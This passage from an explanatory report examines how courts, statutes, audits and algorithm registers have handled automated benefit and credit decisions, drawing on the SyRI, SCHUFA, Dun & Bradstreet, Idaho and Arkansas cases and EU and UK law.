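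SyRI made it hard for people to seek recourse from the start, because the state did not have to tell them that it had produced a risk report on them, although it could keep the report for two years. The state also refused to reveal the risk model, even to the judges, arguing that people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The Hague District Court (2020) therefore could not check the state's claim that SyRI used only a simple decision tree. An agency has a fair reason to hide some details of how it looks for fraud, but the state could have shown them to the court in confidence.

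Individuals could hardly have brought this case, because most would not have known that SyRI had flagged them. The organisations could challenge the law itself without finding someone it had harmed.

Credit scoring raises the question of who made the decision, which also matters when officials sign off automated results. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's Court of Justice, a lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but called its weighting of the data a trade secret, and said that the lender had made the decision. The German court that referred the case warned that this left a gap in the law. SCHUFA could avoid explaining the score because it had not refused the loan, and the lender could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

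The Court of Justice closed much of this gap by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the ruling depended on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. The judgment came more than five years after the woman's first complaint.

Suppose a benefits office buys fraud scores from a company, and its officials stop payment almost every time a score exceeds 80. By the same reasoning, the score could count as the automated decision even though an official signs each letter. To rebut this, the office would have to show that officials often reached a different conclusion. This test is stricter than the American inventory's "principal basis" label, which agencies apply to their own systems.

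In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much to disclose.

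The court suggested that one way to explain a result is to say how different data would have changed it. An agency could tell the cleaner, for example, "You would have received $900 if we had counted your wages month by month." If accurate, that explanation would help her more than a page of code.

### What the statutes allow

Both credit rulings apply the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Parliaments can therefore permit automated benefits decisions, as long as the law includes suitable safeguards. The article guarantees human intervention and a chance to contest the decision under the contract and consent exceptions, but lets legislators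 choose the safeguards for decisions authorised by law. A benefits claimant's protection thus depends on how carefully legislators wrote the law.

Britain kept this rule after leaving the EU but relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now make most automated decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions. They must still inform people, let them comment on and contest a decision, and provide human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A disabled person challenging an automated care decision could often still argue that the agency had no right to automate it. The cleaner, whose claim may involve only wages and rent, would have to rely more on the safeguards that apply after the decision.

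The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies AI as high-risk when public bodies use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits. It requires agencies to have trained people oversee such systems, keep records of how they run and register their use in an EU database. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027. The Act does not cover software that only applies rules people wrote, so it probably would not cover a formula like Robodebt's.

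### Appeals, group cases and audits

An appeal can quickly restore one person's benefits, but the faulty system may keep making the same mistake, as Robodebt did. If one fault cuts care hours for 4,000 people, and 5% appeal and all win, the other 3,800 will still have too few hours.

Group litigation can cover everyone in a programme. In Idaho, 16 named people represented all 3,600 participants. The state had to pay their lawyers $400,234 for the first four years, or about $111 per participant. An individual could never have afforded the total, and the lawyers had to work for years without knowing whether they would be paid. People in states without an organisation that can work on those terms may get no case at all. A victory in one state also does not stop another from buying similar software. The National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues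 State* describes a due process lawsuit over Nebraska's new assessment system.

Having a lawyer does not guarantee access to the people who run an automated system. WNYC's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* (2026) describes a disability rights lawyer in Michigan who could not get a meeting with officials to understand the fault that had caused a client to lose her health coverage.

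An audit could find a fault before anyone sues. The Idaho lawsuit partly served as an audit, because the claimants' lawyers uncovered the missing records and the lack of testing. But a programme manager testified that the department had meant to test the tool regularly and had stopped on legal advice once the case began, presumably because the results could have helped the other side. Legislators could prevent this by requiring regular tests by an outside auditor.

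But auditors usually can't restore anyone's payments, so a claimant still needs a body that can. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) proposes reviews that correct both the individual result and the rule behind it. Under this proposal, the hearing officer who restored Ledgerwood's hours could also have required the department to reconsider the formula for everyone else.

### What legislators knew

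Legislators sometimes approved these systems without being able to see how they worked. Dutch ministers told parliament that SyRI compared existing facts and did not use deep learning, a technique for training complex models on data. The law allowed deep learning, and the court could not confirm the ministers' account but assumed it was correct. Members of parliament had no public description of the model to check it against.

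In 2014 the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on proposed laws, examined SyRI and warned that the list of permitted data was so broad that it was hard to think of personal data it left out. Parliament therefore had a warning about the law's scope, though not about the particular risk model.

The Idaho legislature created the "health and safety" standard in 2011 but left it undefined, and the department wrote no rules to define it. One manager then decided what the phrase meant in many appeals. The legislature could have discovered this by asking for a copy of the written standard.

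Before an Arkansas legislative panel approved the rules that would bring back the algorithm, it heard disabled people testify that the algorithm had left them with too little care. A chairman said that members had taken note of the testimony, but none objected to the rules, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Better information would have changed that result only if it had also changed what legislators wanted.

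Public registers of algorithms would at least show legislators which systems to ask about, but governments have been slow to complete them. In 2023, the US Government Accountability Office found incomplete or inaccurate entries in most of the agency AI inventories it examined. The Netherlands Court of Audit found in 2024 that the Dutch register left out most of the AI systems in use across central government. In 2025, the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised departments for publishing too few records under the government's transparency standard.

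Even a complete register may omit what a claimant most needs to know. An entry that reads "calculates care budgets" would not have revealed that Idaho's hearing officers had no power to change a budget. Legislators would learn more if each entry also had to state who can override the system, how often they do so and when someone last tested its accuracy.

### How much protection the rulings gave

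Courts have repeatedly stopped governments from using harmful systems, sometimes quickly. The first ruling against Arkansas came within a year of the algorithm's launch, and an injunction in Idaho protected people's budgets while the main case continued. Judges also obtained evidence and ordered changes that the Australian Senate could not.

Lasting repairs took much longer. Idaho still lacked a fair system more than nine years after its claimants won, and Arkansas replaced one disputed method with another. In both states, people depended on lawyers from non-profit organisations. We can't tell how many similar systems were never challenged because nobody noticed the fault or because those who did could not find a lawyer. The published rulings are therefore more reliable evidence of what recourse can achieve than of how often people get it.

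Most of these disputes concerned formulas that an expert could examine once the state disclosed them. Abiri distinguishes systems that are opaque because their owners keep them secret from those that are opaque because of their complexity. If a judge orders the disclosure of a learned model, it is no longer secret but is still as complex as before.

Claimants may not always need to know the cause of an error. The Idaho judge found the budget tool unreliable while two experts were still arguing about how to repair it. A court could likewise stop the use of a learned model that was often wrong, without deciding whether the cause was poor data or misalignment. But claimants would first have to prove how often it was wrong, which would require access to a sample of its decisions.
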